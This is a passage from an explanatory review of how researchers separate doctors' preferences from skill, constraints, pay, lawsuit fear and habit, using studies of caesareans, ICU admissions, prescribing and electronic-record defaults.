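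As a check, the researchers let the amount of extra knowledge vary from doctor to doctor, and the results barely changed. In the example, however, the amount varies between groups of patients. Rambachan's test puts no limit on what doctors know privately, but it requires other evidence about how healthy the untested patients were.

The study also assumes that all doctors rank patients in much the same way, so differences in skill will show up as differences in thresholds. A doctor who can't tell who is at risk and scans low-risk patients by mistake will seem to have chosen a low threshold.

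### When no outcome reveals the right choice

Caesarean sections are harder to study than scans, because no later result shows whether a woman who had the operation needed it. In their study of caesareans, *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2013) attribute differences in how doctors respond to a patient's risk mainly to skill, whereas Abaluck and colleagues, in their embolism study, attribute differences in scanning to thresholds.

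Their data cover all births in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006. They first used each mother's recorded characteristics to predict her chance of a caesarean, ρ, across the whole population. The caesarean rate rose during these years, but the ranking of women by risk stayed stable. They then measured how strongly each doctor's decisions followed that ranking. In the notation of Currie and colleagues, doctor *j*'s chance of operating is

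$$\Pr(\text{caesarean}) = (TPR_j - FPR_j)\,\rho + FPR_j.$$

The slope, TPR − FPR, measures diagnostic skill. It is 0.92 for the more skilled doctor in the first table and 0.44 for the less skilled one.

Currie and MacLeod report that a one-standard-deviation improvement in their measure of diagnostic skill reduces the caesarean rate by 15.5% among women in the lower half of the risk distribution and increases it by 5.5% among women in the upper half. Since high-risk women have far more caesareans, they conclude that the overall rate was too low. Better diagnosis raises the total if the upper half has more than 2.8 times as many caesareans as the lower half. The conclusion is striking because researchers in this field mostly worry about unnecessary operations, and a doctor's total number of caesareans would not have revealed it.

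Differences in values can also affect the slope, so the measure reflects skill only if that effect is small. Two doctors with γ = 1 read patients equally well but can have different slopes. A doctor with a threshold of 0 treats 84% of high-need patients and 16% of low-need ones, for a slope of 0.68. A doctor who minds unnecessary surgery more and has a threshold of 1.10 has a slope of 0.44. Currie and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can affect the slope and that they implicitly assume most of the variation comes from skill.

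Unrecorded information can make a more accurate doctor look less skilled. Imagine 100 women whose recorded risk of needing a caesarean is 30% and 100 whose recorded risk is 70%. A doctor who could tell exactly who needed one would operate on 30 women in the first group and 70 in the second. A doctor who looked only at the record, and operated whenever the risk exceeded 50%, would operate on none of the first group and all of the second. If skill is measured by how closely decisions follow recorded risk, the second doctor would score higher, despite making the wrong choice for 60 of the 200 women.

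The risk index describes what New Jersey's doctors usually did, so it shares a weakness with the consensus in the pruning study. If those doctors all operated too readily on some kind of patient, the index would classify those operations as appropriate.

Health outcomes provide an independent check on the measure of diagnostic skill. Women can choose their obstetricians, and those with difficult pregnancies may seek out the best, so Currie and MacLeod used the average skill of the other doctors in each local market to predict the skill of a woman's own doctor. This works if women don't choose where to live for the quality of the obstetricians, and if the other doctors' skill doesn't affect health outcomes once a woman has chosen her own doctor. Mothers and babies did better where diagnostic skill was higher. There would be less reason to expect that result if the high scores had mostly gone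 to doctors who followed the record mechanically or had different values.

The check also has to separate diagnostic skill from surgical skill. Currie and MacLeod therefore looked at women who were almost certain to have a caesarean whichever doctor they saw. Diagnosis hardly matters for these women, so differences in how they and their babies fared measure skill at operating. Births that were almost certain to be vaginal give the equivalent measure for vaginal delivery. Doctors who were good at one type of delivery tended to be good at the other, and skill at delivery also improved outcomes.

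### Too many tests and too few

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a machine-learning model to predict which emergency patients were having a heart attack, and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. They found that doctors tested patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from it, and left patients with predictably high risk untested. Errors in both directions are difficult to attribute to doctors' values at all.

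As in Rambachan's test, if a doctor judges risk correctly, no single risk threshold for testing can explain both needless tests and failures to order needed ones. Fear of a lawsuit, fear of missing a heart attack or a fee for testing would lower her threshold, which would explain only the needless tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that incentives alone can't easily explain the pattern and that doctors make systematic errors of judgment. They suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to features that seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

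The argument holds only if the same doctors make both errors. If one doctor tests patients whose risk is at least 1% and a colleague tests only at 20% or above, their combined records will include tested patients at 1% and untested patients at 15%, even though each doctor has a single threshold. The embolism study helps address this problem by comparing risk factors while holding each doctor's threshold fixed. It also finds that doctors overrate some risks and underrate others.

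The doctors might also have judged risk better than the model because they could see things it could not take into account. An untested patient with a high predicted risk may have looked well, or had an obvious cracked rib. Mullainathan and Obermeyer use later health outcomes to check whether the doctors were right. The patients doctors tested despite a low predicted risk did not often have heart disease, and the high-risk patients they sent home did not do well, as they would have if the doctors had been right.

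A bad outcome in an untested patient doesn't prove that the doctor should have tested. The doctor may have skipped the test because the patient was too frail for the treatment that would follow. Such a patient may well die soon afterwards, and the death would look like a missed heart attack. Comparing shifts addresses this problem better, because testing rates vary between shifts and patients don't usually pick their shift. If high-risk patients do better on shifts with more testing, then they could have benefited from testing, and frailty wasn't a good reason to leave them out. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that a natural experiment of this kind confirmed their findings.

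The distinction between values and judgment matters in practice. A hospital that treats overtesting purely as a problem of incentives might penalise doctors for ordering tests. Doctors would then raise their thresholds for testing and order fewer needless tests, but they would also test fewer of the high-risk patients whose risk they already underestimate.

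## Natural experiments on pay, capacity and workplace

Researchers can use changes in incentives and constraints to find out how much each affects treatment. If a fee rises or a ward fills up while the doctors and the mix of patients stay the same, any change in treatment measures the effect of the fee or the full ward. Economists call this a natural experiment because nobody arranged the change for research. The parts of treatment that stay the same may reflect the doctors' preferences, but they may also reflect habit, skill or a settled belief.

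Suppose a doctor admits 95% of patients with a certain condition to intensive care when a bed is free, and a bed is free 60% of the time. These are her decisions for 100 such patients:

| | A bed is free | No bed is free | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Admitted | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| Share admitted | 95% | 0% | 57% |
| Log-odds of admission | 2.94 | – | 0.28 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the number of patients admitted divided by the number turned away. In the softmax model with β = 1, they equal the difference in value between admitting a patient and not admitting them. A researcher who has only the last column will estimate that difference at 0.28 points, when it is actually 2.94, and conclude that the doctor is close to indifferent.

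A second doctor who always has free beds and admits 57% of these patients would have the same totals. If the hospital opened enough new beds, the first doctor's admission rate would rise to 95%, while the second doctor's would stay at 57%.

The researcher doesn't have to wait for new beds if the hospital records whether one was free at each decision. She can remove admission from the doctor's options in the 40 cases where it was impossible and estimate the log-odds from the other 60, which gives 2.94. If she knows only that beds were free 60% of the time, she can divide 57% by 60% and get 95% again, provided that beds were equally likely to be free for all of these patients. A direct record is much better than an algorithm that infers constraints from the treatments doctors avoid.

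The record of free beds has to be accurate, though. Suppose that in 6 of 60 cases marked "bed free", the bed had already gone to someone else. The doctor would admit about 51 of the 60, or 85.5%, and the estimated log-odds would fall to 1.77. Small errors in the record matter most when a doctor strongly prefers to admit, because she chooses to refuse so few patients.

### Crowded and empty units

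In *ICU Admission Control*, Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015) measured how crowding in intensive care units affects real admissions. They studied more than 70,000 patients who entered 15 hospitals through the emergency department, about a tenth of whom went to intensive care. They counted a unit as busy if its occupancy was above its 95th percentile an hour before the patient left the emergency department. A busy unit reduced the likelihood of admission to intensive care by 53% on average. Patients who arrived at busy times had similar laboratory severity scores to other patients, so differences between patients are unlikely to explain the drop.

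Ignoring crowding would distort the log-odds much less here than in the example, because only about 9% of patients faced a busy unit. If doctors admit 4.7% of patients at busy times and 10% at other times, they admit 9.5% overall, and the log-odds fall only from −2.20 to −2.25. The effect of crowding was also much smaller, or absent for some groups of patients, when Kim and colleagues used a lower cut-off for "busy".

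Doctors may also refuse a patient intensive care when a bed is free. If only one or two beds are left, admitting this patient could mean turning away a sicker one later that night. A researcher who knows only whether a bed was free would misread such a refusal as a judgment that the patient didn't need intensive care. The researcher needs to know how many beds were free, and ideally how many patients the doctor expected.

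Kim and colleagues found that admissions also depended on how many patients had just left the unit, how many emergency patients it had just taken, and how ill the last of those emergency patients was. Hospital staff had suggested these factors. For instance, after a discharge, the doctor in charge of the unit may want a new patient to keep a nurse's hours, and an emergency doctor who has just been given several beds may find it harder to get another. If these explanations are right, the decision results partly from bargaining between two doctors, and a reward function fitted to it would not describe either doctor's preferences.

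The same data show that unrecorded information can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. Intensive-care patients stayed in hospital longer than other patients with similar recorded severity, because doctors send patients to intensive care who look worse in ways the data omit, such as being confused. When Kim and colleagues used crowding to compare similar patients who did and didn't get a bed, they found that intensive care shortened the stay by about a third.

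They found no significant effect on deaths. Doctors in these hospitals told them that crowding rarely keeps out a patient who is likely to die without intensive care, so the method, which can measure benefits only for patients whose admission depends on crowding, mostly misses these patients. This is a weakness for measuring what intensive care achieves, but the pattern of admissions is useful for inferring preferences, because doctors probably value admission most for the patients they admit however full the unit is.

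Spare beds can also raise admissions. In Californian hospitals in the 1990s, each additional empty bed in the neonatal intensive-care unit on the day before a birth raised the baby's chance of admission by about 0.16 percentage points, from an average of 15.5%. The comparison is between births in the same hospital and month, so differences between hospitals can't explain the effect. Relative to each group's usual rate, an extra empty bed raised admissions by 0.4% for babies under 1,500 grams and by 0.9% for those between 1,500 and 2,500 grams. Doctors seem to have had little doubt about admitting the smallest babies and more discretion over the heavier ones.

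Full units turning babies away probably don't fully explain why admissions rose with the number of empty beds. New York's units had ten empty beds on average, and each additional one still raised admissions by about 1% of their usual rate. Hospitals and many of the doctors earned more when they admitted a baby, so they had a financial reason to fill empty beds. But a doctor who worried about every baby would also admit more of them when there was room, so bed counts alone aren't enough to distinguish the two motives.

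Comparing different intensive-care units is less reliable than comparing one unit on different days. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* found that units that usually had free beds admitted younger patients, and more patients at both extremes of severity, than units where beds were scarce. Doctors with free beds may admit patients who are too well or too sick to benefit, but the two kinds of unit may also serve different populations. Across 21 intensive-care units in northern California, admission rates differed by more than occupancy and patients' characteristics could explain. The unexplained variation might reflect doctors' preferences, but hospitals also differ in what their ordinary wards can handle.

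A shortage of intensive care beds may even change what appears in the record as the patient's own wishes. The vignette trial *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions* cites evidence linking scarce beds to changes in the goals of care, meaning whether doctors and families aim to prolong life or provide comfort. It also suggests that a shortage may reflect general strain, which could distract doctors and worsen their judgment. If so, a full unit affects the doctor's beliefs as well as her options, and removing the unavailable option from the model would not fully correct the estimate of her preferences.

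### The last hour of a shift

A doctor's own time is also limited, and it becomes more valuable to her as the end of a shift approaches. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan (2018) found that emergency doctors near the end of a shift accept fewer patients and spend less time on those they accept, and that those patients' care costs more.

*Clocking Out* (2014) reports early figures from this research. Doctors discharged patients who arrived in the last hour of a shift 72% sooner than those who arrived in the middle. They also ordered more tests for these patients and were 18% more likely to admit them to hospital. A doctor who can't stay to see how a patient responds to treatment can admit her so that someone else will monitor her.

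A model that leaves out the time of the decision would treat the extra tests and admissions near the end of a shift as caution. Suppose a doctor admits 25% of patients in the middle of her shift and 29.5% near the end. She may worry just as much about missing an illness all day, but have less time to rule one out near the end. If so, the extra admissions reflect her lack of time, and a hospital that tried to reduce her fear of missing an illness would be addressing the wrong cause.

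Wanting to go home is a preference, but not one about patients. A researcher who defines the clinician's aims broadly would include it in the reward function, while one designing treatment software would leave it out. The shift-end pattern could also have less self-interested explanations. Doctors get tired, and they may admit a patient because a poor handover would be dangerous. They also accept fewer patients near the end of a shift, so they may be choosing different ones.

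Staggered shifts help separate the effect of an approaching shift end from that of the time of day. If one doctor finishes at 10 p.m. and another at 2 a.m., both are working in the same crowded department at 9:30 p.m. Comparing them can't separate the wish to leave from tiredness, because the doctor who is about to finish has usually been working longer.

### What doctors are paid

Payment changes offer a more direct way to see whether doctors pursue aims other than their patients' health. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) studies Medicare's 1997 merger of many of the geographic areas it used to set doctors' fees. Fees rose in some places and fell in others for administrative reasons. On average, a 2% increase in fees led to a 3% increase in the amount of care. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded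 much more than less discretionary treatments.

The data describe whole areas, so the apparently large response to money may combine several effects. Higher fees might lead doctors to recommend operations more readily, practices to buy scanners, and surgeons to work longer hours and clear waiting lists. Only the first effect involves a doctor treating the same patient differently because of the doctor's pay.

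*Physicians' financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management* (Coey, 2015) examines 66,014 heart attacks among privately insured Americans from 2002 to 2007. Doctors could treat these patients with drugs, angioplasty (widening the blocked artery with a balloon), or bypass surgery. Different types of insurance plan paid different amounts for the same treatment, and patients in plans that paid relatively more for invasive treatments received them more often.

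An insurance claim shows the fee for the treatment a patient had, but not the fees for the alternatives. Coey estimated the missing fees from the price of each component, such as an X-ray or a consultation, and the number of components each treatment usually requires. He then used a discrete-choice model, from the same family as the economists' version of the softmax rule, to relate each decision to the fees for the available treatments and the patient's diagnosis and medical history.

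The model implies that doctors use a treatment 3% to 9% more often when its fee rises by 10%, depending on the treatment. Doctors responded less to fees when their patients were sicker. Coey also simulated a bundled payment, a fixed sum for the whole episode regardless of treatment. In the simulation, about 20% of patients received a different treatment, and 18% fewer had angioplasty or bypass surgery.

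Fees also help set the scale of a reward function, which choices alone leave arbitrary. Suppose raising the fee for angioplasty by $500 increases its share from 50% to 55%, which adds 0.2 to the log-odds. If a worse blockage raises the share from 50% to 73%, it adds 1.0, so the doctor acts as if treating it were worth an extra $2,500 to her. The researcher can now compare doctors in dollars, and β cancels out. But a doctor's figure may be high because she cares a great deal about her patients or because she cares very little about money, and the ratio doesn't show which.

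In the model of Currie and colleagues, a large enough fee makes a doctor choose the intensive treatment for every patient, whatever the diagnosis. Her decisions then show that the fee outweighs her medical reasons, but not what those reasons are.

Coey's estimates assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, plan type affects treatment only through fees. This assumption would fail if people with worse heart disease chose certain plans, or if doctors who favour surgery signed up with insurers who pay well for it. Coey found little sign of either. Coey also found that fees matter when comparing employers that offer different plans, rather than individuals who choose them. Patients' choices are less likely to bias this comparison, because people rarely choose an employer for how its insurer pays for angioplasty.

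Even a sound estimate of how fees affect treatment doesn't establish why they affect it. Doctors may be acting out of self-interest, which is the most obvious explanation. Most cardiologists stood to benefit, since a 2007 survey found that doctors owned 73% of cardiology practices. A hospital may also respond first by hiring surgeons or scheduling more operating time, and the doctor may then use what is available. Or she may assume that an insurer pays more for a treatment because it works better, in which case the fee has changed her belief about the treatment.

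Coey cites a survey in which cardiologists almost uniformly denied that money influenced them. Their denials can be sincere even if the fee estimates are correct. If two treatments seem about equally good for a patient, a small financial incentive could decide many cases without any doctor feeling that she had put money first. This would also fit the weaker response to fees among sicker patients, for whom the medical choice may be clearer.

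### Fear of being sued

Doctors may also order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. This motive is hard to measure because nearly every American doctor faces some risk of being sued. Military hospitals allow a comparison, because active-duty service members can't sue over negligent care they receive there, but their family members can.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty patients are younger and fitter than many others, so a simple comparison with their relatives would be misleading. The paper also uses the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed service members into civilian hospitals where they could sue. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

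That 5% is the part of defensive medicine that disappears when a particular patient can't sue. Military doctors also treat patients who can sue, and many trained in civilian hospitals, where they may have learned to order extra scans out of habit. If they order those scans for everyone, the scans would not show up in the comparison. The estimate may therefore understate the effect of abolishing malpractice suits altogether, and it doesn't measure how much of the remaining caution comes from concern for the patient.

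### Doctors who move

When a doctor takes a job in another region, her pay, equipment, colleagues and risk of lawsuits change, but she keeps her training, her values and, at least at first, her habits. In *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, Molitor (2018) followed cardiologists through such moves to see how much of their behaviour stayed the same.

Molitor's 2016 draft studies the decision whether to give a heart-attack patient cardiac catheterisation within two days. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find the blockage, usually as a step towards invasive treatment. Heart attacks suit the method because patients can't shop around in an emergency. The draft covers 19,945 cardiologists who treated Medicare patients between 1998 and 2012, and 3,089 of these cardiologists moved. On average, 43% of patients had the procedure within two days,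 but the rate varied widely between regions.

When a cardiologist moved to a new region, her own rate changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for each point of difference between the two regions' rates. A move from a region with a rate of 40% to one with 52% would raise her rate by 7 to 10 points. Her rate changed within the first year and then stayed about the same relative to the new region's.

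The speed of the change is evidence against a popular theory that doctors learn a style in training and slowly revise it as they see how colleagues' patients do. Under that theory, the shift would have been gradual. Cardiologists who moved late in their careers also adapted about as much as those who moved early, though one would expect them to adapt less if habits hardened with experience.

A shortage of equipment does not seem to explain much either. About 89% of the patients were in hospitals that could perform the procedure, and restricting the analysis to these hospitals barely changed the result. Cardiologists who moved to less aggressive hospitals also changed their practice less than those who moved to more aggressive ones. If missing equipment had been the main constraint, those moving to less aggressive hospitals would have been forced to change. The remaining possible explanations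 include pay, local protocols, colleagues' advice and how easy it is to get a slot in the catheterisation laboratory, all of which come with the new job at the same time.

Molitor also checked whether aggressive cardiologists seek out aggressive regions. Before they moved, cardiologists bound for such regions treated patients much as their colleagues did. This makes the comparison more credible, but the check would miss a cardiologist who wanted to perform more catheterisations and moved because her colleagues held her back. Her rate would match theirs before the move and jump right after it, and the method would attribute the jump to the new region rather than to the preference she already had.

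The study attributes a third of the difference between regions to preferences, which does not mean that preferences account for only a third of how cardiologists decide. If every region had the same mix of bold and cautious cardiologists, and regions differed only in their protocols, a cardiologist who moved would adopt the whole regional difference while remaining as bold or cautious as before relative to her colleagues. Preferences would then explain none of the gap between regions, even if they explained most of the differences between colleagues.

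Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, extended the approach to all specialties and to nearly all the care that Medicare pays for. They followed about 75,000 doctors and 650,000 patients who moved. In their model, the amount of care a doctor gives a patient is

$$y = a + h + \delta - c - g,$$

where *a* is the patient's desire for care, *h* is the medically appropriate amount, δ is the doctor's practice intensity, *c* is the cost of giving care in that place, and *g* covers other costs to the doctor, such as her time. When a doctor moves, *c* and her patients change but δ doesn't. When a patient moves, *a* and *h* go with him.

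Doctors who moved closed only about 40% of the gap between their old and new regions, even though both their patients and their workplace changed. Patients who moved closed roughly half of it. These moves are the basis for the estimate, also cited by Currie and colleagues, that doctors' practice intensity explains at least a third of regional variation. Badinski and colleagues attribute less than 15% to the practice environment and about half to patients. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams's earlier study of patients who moved, likewise attributed 40–50% of the variation to patients' health and preferences.

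These results seem to contradict Molitor's, where the environment mattered about twice as much as the doctor. But Badinski and colleagues found the same thing when they looked at cardiologists alone, who explained little of the regional variation in cardiology, perhaps because their work depends heavily on facilities. How much the doctor matters relative to the environment therefore depends on the type of decision, so an estimate from heart attacks can't be applied to office visits.

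Practice intensity also reflects more than preference. About two-fifths of the doctors' share comes from the mix of specialties, since regions with more specialists use more care. The other three-fifths comes from differences between doctors in the same specialty, which Badinski and colleagues say may reflect skill, experience or beliefs about what works. A doctor who moves would take any of these with her, along with her preferences.

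### Patients who lose their doctor

The reverse design keeps the patient in place and changes the doctor. Fadlon and Van Parys (2020) studied patients whose primary care doctor had retired or moved away. Currie and colleagues report that patients whose new doctor tended to spend more on primary care saw their own spending rise. The patients' health and home town were the same as before, so Fadlon and Van Parys took this as evidence that doctors have distinct practice styles. Ahammer and Schober (2020) found similar results in Austria.

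However, losing a doctor can itself change a patient's care. I.M. Matters' *Losing a primary care physician led to more use of specialty* (2020) describes a study of about 170,000 Medicare patients whose doctors had stopped practising. These patients used specialists, urgent care and emergency departments more than similar patients who kept their doctors. A researcher who simply compared each patient's care before and after the change would mistake some of this disruption for the new doctor's style.

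A researcher can separate the effect of a new doctor from the disruption of losing the old one by comparing patients who have all lost a doctor. Suppose two groups of patients had doctors who spent $500 a year on each of them. One group's new doctors usually spend $600 and the other's usually spend $400, and the disruption adds $40 for everyone. If the patients receive their new doctors' usual care, spending becomes $640 in the first group and $440 in the second. Each group's change in spending includes the $40 from the disruption, but the $200 difference between the groups equals the difference in their new doctors' usual spending.

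This works only if the disruption affects both groups equally and patients don't choose new doctors according to how much care they want. A patient whose arthritis is getting worse may look for a doctor who orders more tests, and her spending would have risen anyway. Changing doctors often means changing clinics too, with different equipment and appointment rules. A group practice allows a cleaner comparison because a patient can see a new doctor in the same building. *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees, 2025) studies the effects of doctors' departures in a system of this kind.

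## Evidence on habit in prescribing and ordering

A patient who changes doctors gets the new doctor's usual treatments. The doctor may give some of these out of habit, and a reward function fitted to the doctor's records would then imply that the doctor values them. But repetition alone doesn't show that a treatment is given out of habit.

### Why repetition does not prove habit

Suppose two doctors treat equal numbers of similar patients, and each patient can take drug A or drug B. The first doctor prefers A and prescribes it 90% of the time. The second prefers B and prescribes A 10% of the time. Neither doctor's last prescription influences her next one. A researcher pools their records without allowing for differences between the doctors, and checks how often one prescription for A follows another.

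| | First doctor | Second doctor | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, when her last prescription was A | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| A, when her last prescription was B | 90% | 10% | 18% |

Neither doctor has a habit, but the pooled figures look like strong evidence of one. The first doctor wrote 90% of the prescriptions for A, so the prescription after an A is usually hers too, and the chance of another A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. In a softmax model with β = 1, each doctor values her favourite 2.2 points above the other drug and gets no bonus for repeating her last choice. If the model treated the two as one doctor, it would find no preference between the drugs and a bonus of 1.5 points for repeating the last choice.

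Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes true state dependence, in which a past event changes what a person will do next, from spurious state dependence, in which the past event only reveals what kind of person she already was. He illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means the event happens. If people have different urns and put back each ball they draw, someone who has drawn red before is more likely to draw it again, but only because her urn probably holds more red balls. If everyone starts with the same urn and each red draw adds more red balls, drawing red itself raises the chance of drawing red again.

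The two explanations predict different behavior after an interruption. If the pharmacy runs out of A for a month, a doctor with a stable preference for A will go back to prescribing it 90% of the time as soon as it is available again. A doctor who was repeating her last choice may keep prescribing B.

### Separating habit from stable differences

The usual remedy is to give each doctor her own baseline, called a doctor-specific effect, and test whether her last prescription still predicts her next one once that baseline is known. In the example it doesn't, because the first doctor prescribes A 90% of the time whatever she prescribed before.

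Separating habit from preference requires long records. Suppose many doctors choose between drugs A and B with no preference and no habit, and the database holds only three prescriptions from each. If we calculate how often A follows A in each doctor's record and then average across doctors, the result is 42%, while the same calculation for A following B gives 58%. The doctors seem to avoid repeating themselves because each doctor's baseline comes from the same few choices that the researcher is trying to explain. Even a long record doesn't help if a doctor prescribes only A, since a fixed preference and an unbreakable habit would both produce it.

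A doctor-specific effect also assumes that a doctor's baseline stays constant. In another of Heckman's urn schemes, a random part of each urn's contents is replaced after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. Recent draws then help to predict the next one, even though no draw affects another. Similarly, a doctor whose patients are sicker for a few weeks each winter would prescribe a stronger antibiotic in runs that a fixed baseline can't explain. In data on married women's employment, Heckman found differences between women that changed over time. Methods that handled these differences badly greatly overstated how much past work affected later work, although a real effect remained for women past their childbearing years.

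The first choice in the data creates another difficulty. Most databases begin in the middle of a doctor's career, so the first recorded prescription already reflects her preferences and her earlier prescriptions. A researcher who treats it as a random starting point will attribute those preferences to habit. With the two doctors above, 82% of records that open with A would have A as the next choice. Following doctors from their first prescription would help, as would modeling how the first recorded choice came about.

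An outside shock can avoid both difficulties if it changes the earlier choice for reasons unrelated to preference. *History Dependence in Drug Demand* (Feng, 2024) uses the launch of new drugs as such a shock. For example, the cholesterol drug Crestor went on sale in the United States in August 2003. Patients who began treatment just before then had to start on another drug, while those who began just after could start on Crestor. The two groups should otherwise be alike, but the later starters were still more likely to be taking Crestor in 2007. Across the drugs studied, starting a patient on a drug raised her chance of taking it four years later by 54 percentage points.

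That is true state dependence, but much of it may not be habit. A patient who has tolerated a drug for a year differs from one who has never tried it, and changing a treatment that works carries some risk. Feng found that patients taking several medicines were more likely to stay on their first drug, which fits this explanation because a new drug could interact with the others. Patients were less likely to stay when the alternative was much better. The study also follows individual patients, whereas a doctor's habit would carry over from one patient to the next. Detecting such a habit would require a shock to what the doctor prescribed for other patients, such as the month without drug A.

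### Favourite drugs

Levine Taub, Kolotilin and colleagues (2011), in *The Diversity of Concentrated Prescribing Behavior*, studied the antipsychotic prescriptions that 17,652 American doctors wrote in 2007. This working paper is an early version of the research that found about two-thirds of a doctor's prescriptions are for one favourite drug, a finding Currie and colleagues cite.

An annual share doesn't show the order of the prescriptions, so it can't distinguish habit from a stable preference. Some of the concentration may also be due to chance. A doctor who liked two drugs equally and wrote only 12 prescriptions would, on average, write 61% of them for whichever drug they prescribed more. With 1,000 prescriptions, the average would be 51%. This could help explain why prescribing was less concentrated among doctors who prescribed more often.

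Poor diagnostic skill can also look like habit. In Currie and colleagues' model, a doctor who can't tell which patients need which treatment gives more of them the one she believes is right for most. Suppose 60% of patients do best on A and the rest on B. A doctor who could identify the two groups would prescribe A 60% of the time, while one who couldn't would do best to prescribe it to everyone.

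Even a doctor who really does repeat her past choices may have a good reason. She knows how to adjust the dose of her favourite drug and which side effects to watch for. Suppose drug A works for 70% of a certain kind of patient in her hands and drug B for 66%, but B would work for 72% if she had treated 20 patients with it. A is the better choice for today's patient. Switching to B would lower the success rate by four percentage points for each of the first 20 patients and raise it by two for each one after that, so she would have to treat 60 patients before the gains made up for the losses. A psychiatrist who sees 200 such patients a year would treat that many in less than four months, but a family doctor who sees five a year would need 12 years.

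Levine Taub and colleagues modeled this kind of learning, and the model fit their data fairly well. Psychiatrists, doctors with more patients and doctors who were not near retirement spread their prescriptions over more drugs. In Heckman's terms, learning is true state dependence, because past prescriptions change what the doctor can do. It differs from habit because her experience makes A the better treatment for the current case. But these patterns don't rule habit out, since an aging doctor who had stopped thinking about alternatives would also concentrate her prescriptions on a few drugs.

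Learning is a much weaker explanation for habit when the products are nearly the same. *The Importance of Doctors’ and Patients’ Preferences in the Prescription Decision* (Coscelli, 2000) studied markets where several brands sell the same molecule and can't compete on price. Experience with one brand should carry over almost completely to another, but Coscelli found that the choice of brand still depended on what the doctor had prescribed before and what the patient had taken before. Keeping a patient on the same brand may be reasonable, because a familiar box is easier to recognise. It is harder to find a medical reason for the doctor's own habit, though she may remember only one of the names or trust one manufacturer.

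*The Demand for Post-Patent Prescription Pharmaceuticals* found that almost all doctors prescribed both brand-name drugs and their cheaper generic equivalents, but that some leaned persistently towards brands and others towards generics. The recorded characteristics of doctors and patients left much of this difference unexplained. Without an outside event that changed doctors' earlier choices, the unexplained part could be called habit or preference with about equal justification.

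Janakiraman, Dutta and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Persistence and Its Implications for Their Response to Promotion*, tested for habit more directly by checking whether a doctor's choice of drug for one patient depended on what she had prescribed to others. They found significant persistence of this kind. It was mostly a lasting trait of certain doctors, more often older ones and those in smaller practices. Visits from sales representatives seemed to influence only non-persistent doctors, while symposium meetings seemed to influence both groups. Lunches and golf influenced neither. If symposia work by presenting evidence, even persistent doctors may be acting partly on beliefs that evidence can change.

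### When the evidence changes

A doctor who repeats a choice because she believes in it should change when she learns that she was wrong, but one who repeats it without thinking may not notice that it was wrong.

In *Changes in Physician Antipsychotic Prescribing Preferences, 2002–2007*, Donohue, O'Malley and colleagues tracked antipsychotic prescribing while new research and regulatory warnings cast doubt on some of the newer drugs. Doctors' preferences among the drugs changed greatly, and their reliance on a favourite drug declined, particularly among psychiatrists. Insurers were also restricting some drugs, so a doctor could have switched drugs without changing her opinion of them.

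*When Technological Advance Meets Physician Learning in Drug Prescribing* reports that doctors in Italy responded quickly to a large trial of cholesterol-lowering statins published in 2010. They changed which patients received the drugs, at what dose, and how often they tested for side effects. Like the cardiologists who adapted within a year of moving, these doctors were not bound by habit. But an influential trial gives doctors a reason to reconsider, and habit could still govern the many choices they have no such reason to revisit.

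### Experiments with defaults

Defaults in electronic records allow a sharper test of how much doctors care about their usual choices. A default is whatever the computer enters on an order unless the doctor changes it. If changing it takes one click, and doctors who used to choose something else now leave it alone, they probably didn't care much about their earlier choice.

In November 2014 the University of Pennsylvania Health System added a box labelled "dispense as written" to its prescription screen. Unless the doctor ticked it, the patient received the generic equivalent of the drug ordered. According to Penn Medicine, the generic share of prescriptions for ten common conditions immediately rose from 75% to over 98%. If the patients were similar before and after the change, doctors left the box unticked for more than nine in ten of the prescriptions that would previously have been for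 brand-name drugs. Penn Medicine's *Default options increase generic prescribing rates* reports that the effect lasted for at least two and a half years.

The study had no control group, but a gradual trend can't easily explain a sudden jump of 23 points. Some doctors may have overlooked the box, but they did use it to insist on the brand in 22% of orders for Synthroid, a thyroid hormone whose levels differ from those of its generic version. The default therefore helped separate habit from preference in the old prescriptions. Doctors had probably written most brand names just because they remembered them, while some of the Synthroid orders reflected a real preference, or at least a belief that the two versions work differently.

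A softmax model fitted to these records would not capture this. With β = 1, a generic share of 75% implies that the doctor values the generic 1.1 points more than the brand, and a share of 98% implies 3.9 points. A researcher who didn't know about the box would conclude that doctors' preference for generics had suddenly become much stronger.

The size of the response also depends on how the default works. In an earlier experiment in the same health system, the software listed only generics, and internal medicine doctors had to open another tab to see the brands. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) reports that generic prescribing rose by only 5.4 percentage points. From this small response alone, one might have concluded that doctors cared a lot about brands.

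The clearest case comes from a hospital that wanted doctors to order a blood test, the platelet count, after transfusions. Doctors ordered it for 7% of patients before it became the default, 59.4% while it was the default, and 7.5% after the researchers switched the default off. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, includes this study and rates its risk of bias as moderate. The default was an outside influence on the doctors' earlier choices, so switching it off tests whether those choices had a lasting effect. If ordering the test had become a habit, or if doctors had come to believe the test was useful because it was the default, some of the increase should have remained. Almost none did, so the default seems to have determined whether the test was ordered for about half of the patients.

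### How many tablets

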